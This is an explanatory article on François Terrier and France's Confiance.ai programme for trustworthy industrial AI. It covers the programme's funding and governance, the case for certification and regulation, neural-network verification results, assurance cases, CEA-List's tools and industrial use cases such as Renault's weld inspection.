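# François Terrier and France's Confiance.ai programme for trustworthy industrial AI

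## What was Confiance.ai, and what part did François Terrier and CEA-List play in it?

Confiance.ai was a French research programme on trustworthy artificial intelligence for industry. It ran from January 2021 to September 2024 and took its name from the French word for trust. Nine large companies and four research organisations founded it, largely with public money, to produce methods and software tools for putting AI into products such as cars, aircraft and factory equipment. François Terrier headed the AI programme at one of those research organisations, the CEA, and helped present Confiance.ai to other researchers.

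The founders cared above all about critical systems, which the launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), defined as products and services whose accidents, breakdowns or errors could have serious consequences for people and property. Most uses of AI fall outside that definition. In *Building trust* (2021), Julien Chiaroni borrowed a French defence minister's example of a program that recommends the wrong film, which spoils an evening but does little other harm. A driverless car that makes a wrong decision, however, can cause a crash.

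Makers of critical systems often need certification, a formal finding by an authority or recognised body that a system meets set requirements. Qualification means showing that a component or tool is fit for its intended use. Machine-learning components make both harder because their behaviour is learned from data, not written out by programmers. Chiaroni wrote that engineers can inspect a neural network's inputs and outputs but cannot guarantee that it has worked correctly in between.

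### The CEA and CEA-List

The CEA (Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives) is France's public research body for atomic and alternative energies. At the end of 2019 it had 20,181 employees and an annual budget of €5 billion, according to the trade publication ActuIA. In December 2022 it had four divisions: defence, civil nuclear and new energies, fundamental research, and technology research (CEA, 2022).

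CEA-List belongs to the CEA's technology research division and specialises in digital systems, with sites at Saclay, south of Paris, and in Grenoble. ActuIA's profile *CEA List* put its staff at 800 research engineers and technicians. In its activity report for 2021, CEA-List (2022) gave its three fields as AI, digital trust and the industry of the future, and counted Confiance.ai among the large national projects it contributed to. Since 2006 it has held the Carnot label, which the state gives to research institutes that work closely with companies. Most of its income comes from industrial partnerships, either direct contracts or joint French and European projects, so it has its own reasons to want AI that industrial customers can get certified.

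### Terrier's career

Terrier earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence and then spent ten years working on expert systems, programs that reason from rules and facts about a specialist field. He used three-valued logic, which adds a third value to true and false; temporal logic, which deals with change over time; and fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. From 1994 he directed research on systems and software engineering. As head of the CEA department for that subject, he led work on open tool chains for developing a product, from the first requirements to integration in equipment. His own research combined models of particular industrial domains with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for all inputs in a defined set, whereas testing checks only samples. In 2019 he took charge of building the CEA's trustworthy AI programme, and in 2022 he became director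 of programmes at CEA-List.

These dates follow the biography in Terrier's *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), which is the fullest and appears in a paper under his own name. SIDO's *François Terrier*, a trade fair biography, gives 2020 rather than 2019 as the year he took over the CEA's strategic programme on AI. The dates may both be right, because he seems to have held two overlapping responsibilities. RTO Innovation Summit's *François Terrier* lists the AI programme of the CEA's technology arm separately from CEA-List's strategy for trusted AI. Terrier dates the CEA's strategy on trusted AI to 2018, a year before he took charge of the programme. By either date, he was in post before Confiance.ai began.

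### The Grand Défi

Confiance.ai was part of a Grand Défi ("great challenge"), the French state's name for an investment programme in breakthrough technology. France's Innovation Council launched this one to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. Chiaroni directed it from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office that manages state investment plans for the Prime Minister.

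Chiaroni argued for a broad programme, starting from the claim that an algorithm cannot be certified by itself. A manufacturer builds data, algorithms and electronics into a car as one system that performs a function in a particular setting, and confidence in the product has to cover the whole system. That requires methods for designing safe systems, ways to assess them, and rules and standards to certify them against. Chiaroni left large questions about assessment open, including how many tests are enough and how to tell whether the data cover the conditions in which the system will work.

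The Grand Défi had a pillar for each of these needs: technology, evaluation of applications, and standards. Confiance.ai was the technology pillar. Its partners also wanted to provide a technical framework for the European Union's AI regulation, which was still a proposal in 2021.

Industry had already asked for something of the kind. In July 2019 eight French industrial companies signed a manifesto on AI in the service of industry, and six of them later helped to found Confiance.ai: Airbus, Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. The partners then spent nine months preparing a roadmap with five lines of work:

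- characterising AI components
- building trust into them by design
- engineering data and knowledge
- engineering whole systems that contain AI
- embedding AI in equipment with limited computing resources

In their February 2021 slides, *Methods and tools for trusted AI*, Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault planned for the programme to begin with learning from data in applications of low criticality. It would then move to knowledge-based AI in applications of medium criticality, and by 2024 to hybrid AI, which combines the two approaches, in highly critical applications.

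### Members, money and staff

The partners presented the programme to the public on 1 July 2021, at a Valeo research centre for autonomous vehicles, six months after work began. The nine founding companies were Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus (aircraft), Atos and Sopra Steria (IT services), Naval Group (warships), Renault (cars), Safran (aircraft engines), Thales (defence and aerospace electronics) and Valeo (car parts). The CEA, Inria (the national institute for computer science) and two technological research institutes, IRT SystemX and IRT Saint Exupéry, which bring companies and public laboratories together for applied research, also took part.

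Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024, the largest of any technology research programme in the national AI strategy that France had launched in 2018. The Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA), a state fund for long-term investment, provided €30 million, and the members presumably provided the other €15 million.

Later documents credit a different fund. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024), a release on the programme's closing conference, names France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan, as the source of the money. The change happened gradually. Bruno Bonnell, who headed France 2030, opened the programme's annual conference in October 2022, but ActuIA still placed the programme under the PIA that autumn. The state most likely relabelled an existing commitment, since the SGPI, where Chiaroni had directed the Grand Défi, also runs France 2030, and Bonnell dated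 the investment to 2021. Nothing suggests a second grant, so the PIA and France 2030 funding should not be added together.

*Programme « Confiance.ai »* reports that more than 300 full-time equivalents worked at two project sites, Saclay and Toulouse. If that meant 300 posts in each of four years, the €45 million budget would come to €37,500 per post per year, too little to pay and equip research engineers. Either the partners were counting person-years over the whole programme, or the members paid much of the salary cost from outside that budget.

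The work fell into seven projects, which CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Days* (2022), the programme of the October 2022 conference, lists with their presenters:

- process, methodologies and guidelines
- a strategy for integration, verification, validation and qualification, leading towards certification
- integration of the tools, and trials on use cases, the industrial applications that partners supplied
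- data, information and knowledge engineering
- design of trustworthy AI
- characterisation and qualification of trustworthy AI
- AI embedded in target hardware

Other organisations joined through open calls. The first call, for start-ups and small firms, was issued on the day of the public launch. By March 2024 CEA-List counted 25 industrial partners, including 15 start-ups, and 17 academic partners. The second edition of the programme's white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), gives the final number of partners as over 50.

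### Who steered the programme

IRT SystemX set up and ran the programme. Its scientific coordinator was Bertrand Braunschweig, who had earlier directed Inria's research centres in Rennes and Saclay and coordinated France's national AI research programme.

A steering committee oversaw the projects. Emmanuelle Escorihuela chaired it at the launch in July 2021, Gelin in 2022, and Mattioli by March 2024. Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired the executive committee in March 2024. In his slides for a November 2025 talk, *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025), he described himself as the programme's former president, which probably refers to that post. Gelin, Mattioli and Mangeant all came from industrial members, which fits the programme's purpose as Escorihuela described it at the launch. She said that demonstrations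 of AI were plentiful and that the hard part was to industrialise them for critical uses.

### What the documents show of Terrier's part

Terrier is not named among these officers. The documents that name the chairs do not list the committee's other members, so it is unclear whether he sat on it for the CEA.

Terrier spoke publicly for the programme alongside its scientific coordinator and the then chairman of its steering committee. The three wrote Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022), *The wall of safety for AI*, which introduced AI safety researchers to the programme's approach. On 1 March 2022 they also chaired a ninety-minute session on Confiance.ai at SafeAI, an academic workshop on AI safety, and gave its opening talk. The speaker notes in SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* (2022) give Braunschweig's and Gelin's posts in the programme, but Terrier's note covers only his work at the CEA, where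 he directed the AI programme and coordinated research on trust, frugality (doing more with less data and energy) and embedded systems. This suggests that he took part on the CEA's behalf, but it is only weak evidence that he held no formal post in the programme, because a short biography can leave things out.

Terrier's 2023 paper also suggests this, since it credits the French government with launching Confiance.ai and then discusses "the approach adopted at the CEA" as a separate matter. By contrast, his steering role in another national research programme is clearly documented. *PEPR IA*, a page from LISN, a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay, names him as the CEA's pilot for that programme.

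As head of the CEA's AI programme, Terrier probably had a large say in what the CEA contributed to Confiance.ai, though no document records which decisions were his. The best figure for the size of that contribution comes from his slides for a lecture on 9 December 2022. *Responsable development of AI for industry and society* (Terrier, 2022) put the CEA's involvement at 35 people plus tools. The slides survive as a copy in a student's online repository, and the figure is Terrier's own count at one date. It would be about 12 per cent of the programme's 300 full-time equivalents, but the comparison is unreliable because the 300 may be a total of person-years.

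Other CEA-List researchers presented much of the institute's technical work. At the October 2022 conference, Morayo Adedjouma co-presented the project on the route to certification, and Angélique Loesch co-presented the one on data and knowledge engineering. Each also chaired a workshop. Terrier was not among the listed speakers. In March, Adedjouma and Eric Jenn of IRT Saint Exupéry had spoken at the SafeAI session about assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property.

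## Why did Terrier hold that trust in AI needs safety engineering and regulation?

In *No Trust without regulation!*, the short paper behind two invited talks in 2023, Terrier argued that industry can rely on AI in a critical system only if someone can certify its safety. He held that this certification requires standards and regulation suited to AI. His model was the way engineers already build software for aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations.

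### From requirements to regulation

Engineers of critical software begin by specifying precisely what a system must do, so that they can check the system against the specification. They divide the requirements into functions, the functions into sub-functions and those into single actions. Terrier wrote in his 2022 lecture slides that they can then deduce and justify every instruction and value in the program. For example, an inspector can trace a threshold in a braking program back to a requirement.

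Machine learning breaks that trail in two places. First, developers usually define the task through examples, such as pictures with and without pedestrians, and never write down what a pedestrian is. Second, training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the examples, and no requirement explains why a given parameter has its value. The 2023 paper makes this second point about a "hyper-parameter", which normally means a setting that developers choose before training, but the argument fits only the parameters that training produces.

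Terrier had a similar complaint about symbolic AI, in which people write the rules themselves. Anyone can read a single rule, but developers have rarely derived the whole set step by step from requirements. He therefore objected to trial-and-error development in general, a problem that the opacity of neural networks makes worse.

Engineers have no specification to verify an AI component against and no trace with which to justify it part by part. They can still test it, and Terrier called tests fundamental at the current state of the art. But there are too many possible inputs to try them all, and it is hard even to define what share of them a set of tests has covered. According to the slides, AI "breaks all principle of safety certification processes". Industry therefore needs new qualification standards to settle what evidence is enough, and regulation to make suppliers produce it. One slide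 summarises the argument as a chain of four words: trust, certification, regulation, standardisation.

The early steps are hard to dispute, but the step from standards to regulation needs more support, since an industry can agree on a standard without a law. Terrier came closest to giving a reason in June 2022, in a public conversation with the novelist Raphaël Granier de Cassagnac printed in the CEA's magazine, Les Défis du CEA (2022). He said that some large companies had lobbied for the AI alone to bear responsibility, "in other words, nobody", and he welcomed a European law that would place it on makers and users. This is a reason for regulation because a voluntary standard cannot settle who is responsible for an accident.

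### Two views of trust

European policy documents list many qualities of trustworthy AI, among them fairness, traceability, explainability, robustness and accuracy. Terrier pointed out that their definitions were unsettled and that some of them overlap or conflict. He sorted them into two views of trust:

- The usage view asks whether people should accept what a system does. It covers fairness, transparency, explanations for the user, ethics and effects on society.
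- The engineering view asks whether a maker can get the system qualified or certified for a particular field. It covers safety, reliability, cybersecurity, robustness, traceability and the ability to predict and understand internal behaviour.

Terrier considered safety engineering and regulation both necessary and said that each depends on the other. For critical systems he put the engineering view first, because a product cannot enter service without certification. A fair and transparent flight-control function is of no use to an aircraft maker that cannot certify it. He also thought the two views belonged to communities with different habits. According to the 2022 slides, AI researchers see an AI component as software, while safety specialists see it as part of a physical system.

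In a 2022 conversation, Terrier cited a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud that had developed a statistical bias against foreigners. He concluded that makers must qualify systems before using them, by checking the labels people attached to the data, analysing what the system has learned and looking for unexpected effects. He treated the bias as a failure to qualify the system properly. Those checks might well have exposed it, but safety engineering has no method for deciding which differences in treatment are unjust, so someone would still have had to make that judgment.

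### The walls facing AI

A year before the 2023 paper, Braunschweig and colleagues had described five "walls" that AI was fast approaching: trust, energy, safety, human interaction and "inhumanity". By inhumanity they meant that machines lack common sense, causal reasoning and slow, deliberate thought. They also listed security as a sixth wall in their abstract. They thought any one wall could stop progress and bring on a third "AI winter", like the periods in the 1970s and 1990s when funding and interest ran out.

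Most of the obstacles involved safety. An attacker who slightly alters an image can make a car accelerate when it should stop, and a system that misunderstands an instruction may supply the wrong medicine. This helps explain why the programme narrowed its subject. It kept the word "trust" to leave room for other factors, but the three wrote that in the first phases "Trustworthy" could be understood as "Safe".

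That focus on safety left out several concerns. The programme postponed dedicated work on cybersecurity and human interaction, and considered energy only where saving resources might affect safety. It did not address inhumanity, which the three thought needed long-term research. Fairness and social responsibility, which they had noted in international standards work on trust, had no obvious place in a programme about safety.

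They also recognised that trust has social causes, such as approval by peers, reputation and a label from a trusted third party. Certification supplies only the label, and people may distrust a certified system and often trust uncertified products. Terrier's argument therefore supports only the claim that nobody can certify the safety of AI without suitable standards, which is weaker than the claim in his paper's title.

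### Three situations for formal methods

Makers of conventional critical systems partly make up for the limits of testing with formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques that Terrier used in his own research. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem for a neural network f, which is to decide whether a required property ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in a set X of permitted inputs. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails, and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

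What such a proof is worth depends on what engineers can write down for X and ψ. Terrier distinguished three situations on that basis.

In symbolic AI, each rule or constraint has an exact mathematical meaning, so tools can reason about it. The difficulty is that one application has so many rules, often without any hierarchy, and no specification for the whole. Terrier advised developers to work with verification specialists from the start and, if necessary, to use design languages that guarantee properties such as consistency by construction.

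Some learned systems, typically control functions, have a formal specification. One example is the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, on which the programme also tried its methods. The specification defines correct behaviour mathematically, so engineers can check whether the trained network complies, but this is difficult because a verifier must examine so many combinations. Terrier added that a simulator can serve as the specification when developers have used one to build the network.

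Most image recognition belongs to the remaining situation, learned systems without a formal specification. Nobody can write a formal property ψ that means "there is a pedestrian in this picture", but engineers can define a disturbance, such as a range of brightness, and try to prove that it does not change the system's answer. The most common version is local robustness, which requires the network to assign class c to every input within a distance ε of a sample x₀ that belongs to c.

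Terrier cited one industrial case that used both kinds of proof, compliance with a specification and robustness. The system, from the engineering company Technip Energies, detects broken mooring lines on offshore drilling platforms. He reported that the analysis formally demonstrated the system's safe operating domain and its robustness to realistic disturbances of the input data. The case is evidence that formal methods had been used on an industrial problem, but the paper doesn't show how hard the problem was, because it gives no figures for the size of the network, the range of the disturbances or the share of cases proved.

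### How far proof now scales

The most familiar objection is that proof becomes impractical as networks grow. Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or output zero. If a verifier cannot determine in advance which a unit will do, it may have to check both cases, and n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The best tools avoid most of this work by calculating bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs. They split the region, or the cases for a unit, only where the bounds are too loose.

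Terrier answered that the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had written in 1979 that "program verification is bound to fail", but certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend formal methods. Work on verification has since gone further. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) is about using language models to drive proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel.

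Neural-network verification has also advanced since he wrote. The best measure is the annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. CEA-List's tool, PyRAT, came third with 2,679. PyRAT can divide up the input region using a method that Terrier and four colleagues published in 2022.

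| Network | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Verification has become much faster for ACAS Xu, the case Terrier used to illustrate the problem of combinations. Early runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per property, the leading tools settled all 186 properties. They proved that 139 hold and found counterexamples showing that the other 47 do not.

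A network's size alone no longer predicts how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its 18 problems change only a single pixel, and transformers use operations that are harder to bound. The team that proposed the transformer problems, which also develops α,β-CROWN, had removed the easy ones. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs checking because the test set has almost no false properties that could expose a mistaken proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

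Verification tools can be wrong, like any other software, which matters if a certifier relies on them. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, finished second and gave none.

Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem, and work on language models illustrates the difficulty. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that small disturbances would not change the next word, or piece of a word, predicted by GPT-2. That model has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. For disturbances within one very small radius, the method succeeded in 54 per cent of cases, or 40 per cent with a safety margin wide enough to remove the false certificates that sampling had uncovered.

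The network that a tool verifies can also differ from the program that runs in a product. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for tools that check the actual software at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. Terrier had raised the same concern about embedded systems. He asked, but did not answer, how engineers could confirm that a version optimised for small hardware still matched the one they had checked, and what hardware faults might do to it.

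### Stable answers can be wrong

A network can be stable and still be wrong, and faster tools do not solve that problem. A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to chosen samples, so it does not establish that the network will classify the next image correctly. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition classified only 60 and 62 per cent of undisturbed test images correctly. They would still misclassify about four images in ten even if every robustness problem had ended in a proof.

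The range of disturbances is also narrow. In the transformer tests, each pixel value could change by only one step on a scale of 255, unlike the changes caused by fog or a dirty lens. Training networks to resist larger disturbances can make them less accurate. One competition network, trained to resist changes of two steps, classified 84 per cent of images correctly, and for 66 per cent of images its answer was both correct and provably stable. For a network of the same type trained to resist eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

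Terrier did not present robustness as a sufficient test. In his scheme, engineers first analyse the risks and define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The 2022 slides quote a recommendation from the report on an early Tesla crash that makers should restrict automated driving to the conditions they designed it for. An ODD helps engineers choose relevant disturbances and keep the system out of situations they have not examined, but it does not define "heavy rain" as a mathematical set of images. A simulator can substitute for the missing specification, but safety then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world.

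Even a proved property may cover only part of what matters. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes training a network to meet a formal safety specification but does not evaluate how well it performed otherwise. The paper also cautions that some systems have no suitable property to prove. The comparison with 1979 is weakest for these systems. The doubters of that time were wrong about programs whose developers could write a specification, but better proof tools cannot supply one for a network whose task nobody has defined.

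### Late standards and missing liability rules

Terrier's plan also depends on standards arriving in time and being precise enough to use. His 2022 slides gave December 2024 as the date for harmonised standards, but the standards bodies missed it. Anyone who follows these European technical standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Mélanie Gornet found that the standards bodies were avoiding hard value judgements by keeping AI standards too general to tell a company how to comply. She also found that large multinationals were over-represented in the work. Her criticism applies most to fairness and other parts of the usage view. Robustness and reliability should be easier to standardise, although she argued that even technical-looking definitions contain value judgements.

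Terrier admitted that dependability engineering for AI was "still in its infancy", but thought that experience with conventional software would let it adapt fairly quickly. He responded to the slow development of standards by helping to write them. The CEA sat on international and European standards committees and took part in Adra-e, a European project that monitored AI standards and made recommendations.

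Liability, which the subtitle of his paper names beside regulation and standards, has fared worse. The European Commission effectively abandoned the proposed AI Liability Directive in its 2025 work programme. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) argued that this deprived people harmed by AI of potential protection and companies of legal certainty. The decision also weakened the part of the legal framework closest to Terrier's argument for regulation, which was that a person or company must answer for what an AI system does.

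## What methods and tools did the programme build, and what did the tests show?

Confiance.ai's end-to-end methodology is a guide to the engineering steps from defining a machine-learning component's task to running it in service. The programme started before the relevant standards were finished, so its engineers worked from drafts. They took the overall order of steps from ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and AS 6983, on machine learning in aviation. They filled in the detail by reading the programme's own research and interviewing the people who had done it. Awadid, Robert and Langlois explained in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (2024) that standards are general by nature, and the programme wanted to give engineers concrete instructions.

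The partners also compiled a catalogue of software. According to CEA-List, it contained more than 60 components by March 2024, including 30 that the partners had developed within the programme. The others came from elsewhere.

### From the task to the product in service

Engineers begin with what the whole system must do and derive requirements for the machine-learning component, with numerical tolerances where possible. They also define its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. The programme's best-documented use case, from Renault, was a system that judges welds from photographs. The ODD for a public competition based on it, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* (2025), allowed brightness of 60 to 140 lumens, rotation of up to 10 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres in the part's position. For any image outside the ODD, the component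 had to answer "unknown" and leave the decision to a person.

Engineers have to specify part of a machine-learning system's behaviour through labelled examples. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues suggested in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) that engineers could treat training data as detailed requirements. To prepare the data, engineers turn the ODD into a list of attributes, such as brightness and angle, and collect examples that cover the range of each, including rare conditions. They then divide the examples into a training set for adjusting the model's parameters, a validation set for choosing between settings, and a test set held back for measuring performance.

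Next, engineers choose a type of model and train it, and some techniques build in robustness at this stage. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a change in the input never causes a larger change in the output. Adversarial training adds deliberately disturbed examples to the training data. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input.

To verify the trained model, engineers measure its accuracy and then properties such as robustness. The programme advised them to test robustness on disturbed data first and to attempt a formal proof only if the tests went well, because proofs take more resources. Mattioli and colleagues estimated that a valid demonstration by testing could require millions of samples in the worst case. They described formal methods and simulation as promising but still at an early stage.

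A model that passes these checks may still be too large or slow for the product. Embedded processors limit size, weight, power consumption and response time. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* explains that engineers look for a workable combination of hardware and software through past experience, analysis and mainly experiment. They must also show that the properties they verified earlier still hold for the version on the device.

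Engineers monitor the product once it is in service. The programme wanted components that could raise an alert as they approached the edge of their ODD and stop when they left it. New operating data can also show that conditions have changed and the model needs retraining.

Awadid and colleagues admitted that the methodology did not yet cover every step. Researchers had tried each method separately on a use case but had not yet tested several in sequence on the same one, which could reveal any faults that arise between steps.

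### Assurance cases

An assurance case organises the evidence from all these steps. Engineers state a claim about the system and choose a strategy for dividing it into smaller claims. They continue until each claim is narrow enough for a test result, proof or measurement to support it. For example, the claim that a weld classifier is robust to blur within its ODD could depend on three smaller claims:

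- The ODD includes all the blur that vibration on the production line normally causes. Measurements from the factory's cameras would support this.
- The classifier stays accurate throughout that range. The evidence would be tests on blurred images and perhaps a proof.
- The system passes images with more blur to an operator. Tests of the monitoring software would support this.

In their 2022 slides for the programme, *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases*, Adedjouma, Chenevier and colleagues start from the simpler claim that a machine-learning system is robust. They link each claim to an engineering activity and consider how that activity could fail. Engineers may have several strategies for one claim, each with its own limitations.

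IRT Saint Exupéry saw a particular need for this method in AI, where engineers cannot rely only on practices validated by long use and standards. Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* describes an add-on that the partners commissioned for Capella, a system design tool. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (2024), by Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, later presented software that generates a verification plan from the argument. Such a plan can reveal missing evidence, but the argument still depends on its assumptions. For example, the case could look complete and still be wrong if the factory measured blur on a quiet day.

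### CEA-List's tools

CEA-List contributed three tools that help at different points in the process. Only AIMOS is clearly a product of the programme.

People use Pixano to annotate data, for instance by marking and labelling objects in images. Braunschweig and colleagues identified it as a CEA tool and cited a 2020 paper for it, so the CEA had probably started developing it before Confiance.ai began. They mentioned it with DebiAI, an IRT SystemX tool for exploring datasets and finding bias.

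AIMOS automatically alters a model's inputs and counts how often the model responds as expected. This technique, called metamorphic testing, is useful because testers often don't know the correct answer for a new input but do know how the answers to two related inputs should compare. For example, a slightly darker photograph of a defective weld should still produce the answer "defective". If two aircraft meet in a mirror image of an earlier encounter, the advice should be mirrored too. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, published in April 2023, credits the development of AIMOS to Confiance.ai. The article also mentions formal methods, but AIMOS runs tests rather than producing proofs.

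CAISAR is a common front end to verification tools that accept different formats and suit different problems. An engineer describes the model, the permitted inputs and the required property once, and CAISAR translates the description for each tool. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues introduced it in *CAISAR* (2022). By 2025, it worked with nine tools, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, *The CAISAR Platform*, 2025). Confiance.ai used CAISAR, but CEA-List developed it separately and maintains it with its own team. The 2025 paper acknowledges funding from two other state-backed projects, SAIF and DeepGreen.

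### A robustness proof worked by hand

A small example shows what a verification tool has to calculate. Suppose a classifier accepts a part if the score s = 3x − 4y is positive, where x and y are two measurements. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, the score is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the classifier accepts the part.

Now suppose each measurement may shift by up to ε in either direction. The score is lowest when x falls by ε and y rises by ε, which reduces it by 3ε and 4ε:

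lowest s = 1.0 − 7ε

For ε = 0.05, the lowest score is 0.65, which is still positive, so this one calculation proves acceptance for every pair of measurements in the range. For ε = 0.15, the lowest score is −0.05 and the decision can flip, as it does at x = 0.45 and y = 0.35. The proof works for any shift smaller than 1/7, or about 0.143.

This is easy because the score is a weighted sum, so the signs of the weights determine where it is lowest. A real network passes thousands of inputs through layers of units, many of which output zero for negative signals. A change to an input that lowers the score in one part of the range may therefore raise it in another.

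The tool also has to track how the units depend on one another. If two units both calculate x − y and a third subtracts one result from the other, the answer is always 0. But for ε = 0.05, a tool that records only each unit's range, 0.3 to 0.5, will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Such errors grow from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to prove anything. PyRAT reduces these errors with shapes called zonotopes, which record how values depend on the same inputs.

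Requirements can be harder to prove, even for small networks, when engineers state them in their natural form. Specialists describe ACAS Xu's behaviour in real distances and speeds, but its networks take rescaled numbers. CAISAR can add the rescaling to the network, so a tool checks the requirement as the specialists wrote it. Alberti and colleagues tried this on ten properties. PyRAT, which later settled every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition, settled six of them in the usual rescaled form but only two in real units. It ran out of time on the others, usually after about four minutes.

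The experiment also showed why it is useful to run several tools on one specification. The Python version of the Marabou verifier reported counterexamples to three properties that should have held, and comparison with other tools exposed the mistake.

Engineers can also use CAISAR to ask whether an optimised network still matches the original, a question Terrier had raised about embedded systems. In a test on two networks with five inputs each, every verifier ran out of time before establishing whether the outputs always stayed within 0.125 of each other.

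### Renault's weld inspection

Renault's system was a neural network that classified photographs of chassis welds to help an operator find faulty ones. Renault chose this technique because people without software expertise could train it. The welds affect the car's safety, so a missed defect could be serious. Braunschweig and colleagues called the classifier's performance "very good", without giving a figure, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it. The programme set out to build arguments that might persuade them.

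High accuracy alone was weak evidence that a program could find defects. Only 500 of the 22,851 Renault images used in the 2025 competition showed defects, so a program that approved every weld would be 97.8 per cent accurate and miss every defect. If the original data were similarly unbalanced, the managers had good reason to ask for more evidence.

Engineers therefore altered the photographs to imitate poor lighting, motion blur, loss of focus, and dead pixels or columns in the camera's sensor. They measured how accuracy changed as each disturbance increased. The 2022 paper gives an example for brightness but no figure for how much disturbance the classifier could tolerate. It notes that only Renault could say which disturbances were realistic and how the results related to its quality requirements. CEA-List later used AIMOS to rank several models by their stability on increasingly blurred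 images, but its article gives no scores.

The team also made explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. One method, occlusion, covers each part of the image in turn and records how much the result changes. Using methods including occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP, the team found that the classifier relied mainly on a particular part of the weld. Such a map can reveal that a model has learned to rely on the background, and it can help an inspector find a defect. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a classifier can rely on the right part of the image and still give the wrong result. By early 2022 the programme had tried about a dozen explanation methods and tools, and Braunschweig and colleagues reported that none fully solved the problem.

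In April 2023 CEA-List said that Renault planned to integrate AIMOS into its quality control. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) described the weld case as the first end-to-end evaluation of the methodology, which began to fill the gap Awadid and colleagues had identified. Neither account reported that the quality managers had accepted the system.

According to the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a human operator still inspected Renault's welds in 2025 because of the legal implications for users' safety. Renault wanted an AI component to check the welds first so that the operator had fewer to inspect. The competition's scoring set a more useful target than accuracy, because it penalised missed defects more than "unknown" answers and also covered robustness, explanations and the ability to recognise images outside the operational design domain (ODD).

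### Collision avoidance and other cases

Airbus supplied the ACAS Xu case. The original system looks up its advice to unmanned aircraft in large tables, which neural networks can approximate using far less memory. CEA-List used AIMOS to test 45 such networks on mirrored encounters, where the advice should be mirrored too. It reported that 42 of the networks were more than 95 per cent stable by this measure, and the other three were 60 to 70 per cent stable.

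Girard-Satabin and colleagues had earlier published averages for each type of advice. The networks gave the expected answer in 99.8 per cent of cases when the original advice was to turn right, 95.3 per cent when it was to turn left and 89.7 per cent when no manoeuvre was needed. These are among the programme's clearest measurements and exposed a weakness in some of the networks, although, as with robustness, consistent advice can still be wrong.

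For most other cases, the partners reported benefits without measurements. The table combines the 2024 release with a 2025 brochure from IRT SystemX.

| Company and task | Measured result reported | Benefit reported without a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Air Liquide: counting bottles outdoors | Night counting errors halved; precision above 98% | Software in use in production |
| Thales: finding objects in aerial images | None | Better training data, with synthetic images added |
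| Safran: visual inspection for possible defects | None | DebiAI effective in trials |
| Valeo: understanding road scenes | None | Data-quality software included in its engineering methods |

Air Liquide's bottle-counting system was trained mainly on images taken in daylight and good weather. The NeuralDE software library removed raindrops and snowflakes from new images and made night scenes look like day, so the company did not have to retrain the model. If the reported "precision" means the share of bottles counted correctly, night errors fell from less than 4 per cent to less than 2 per cent. This is the programme's clearest practical success, but a wrong inventory is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the result is weak evidence that the methods would satisfy a certifier.

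Thales described its results as initial steps towards industrial use. The programme's first list of use cases had put aerial images under Airbus, so Thales may have taken over that case or supplied a similar one.

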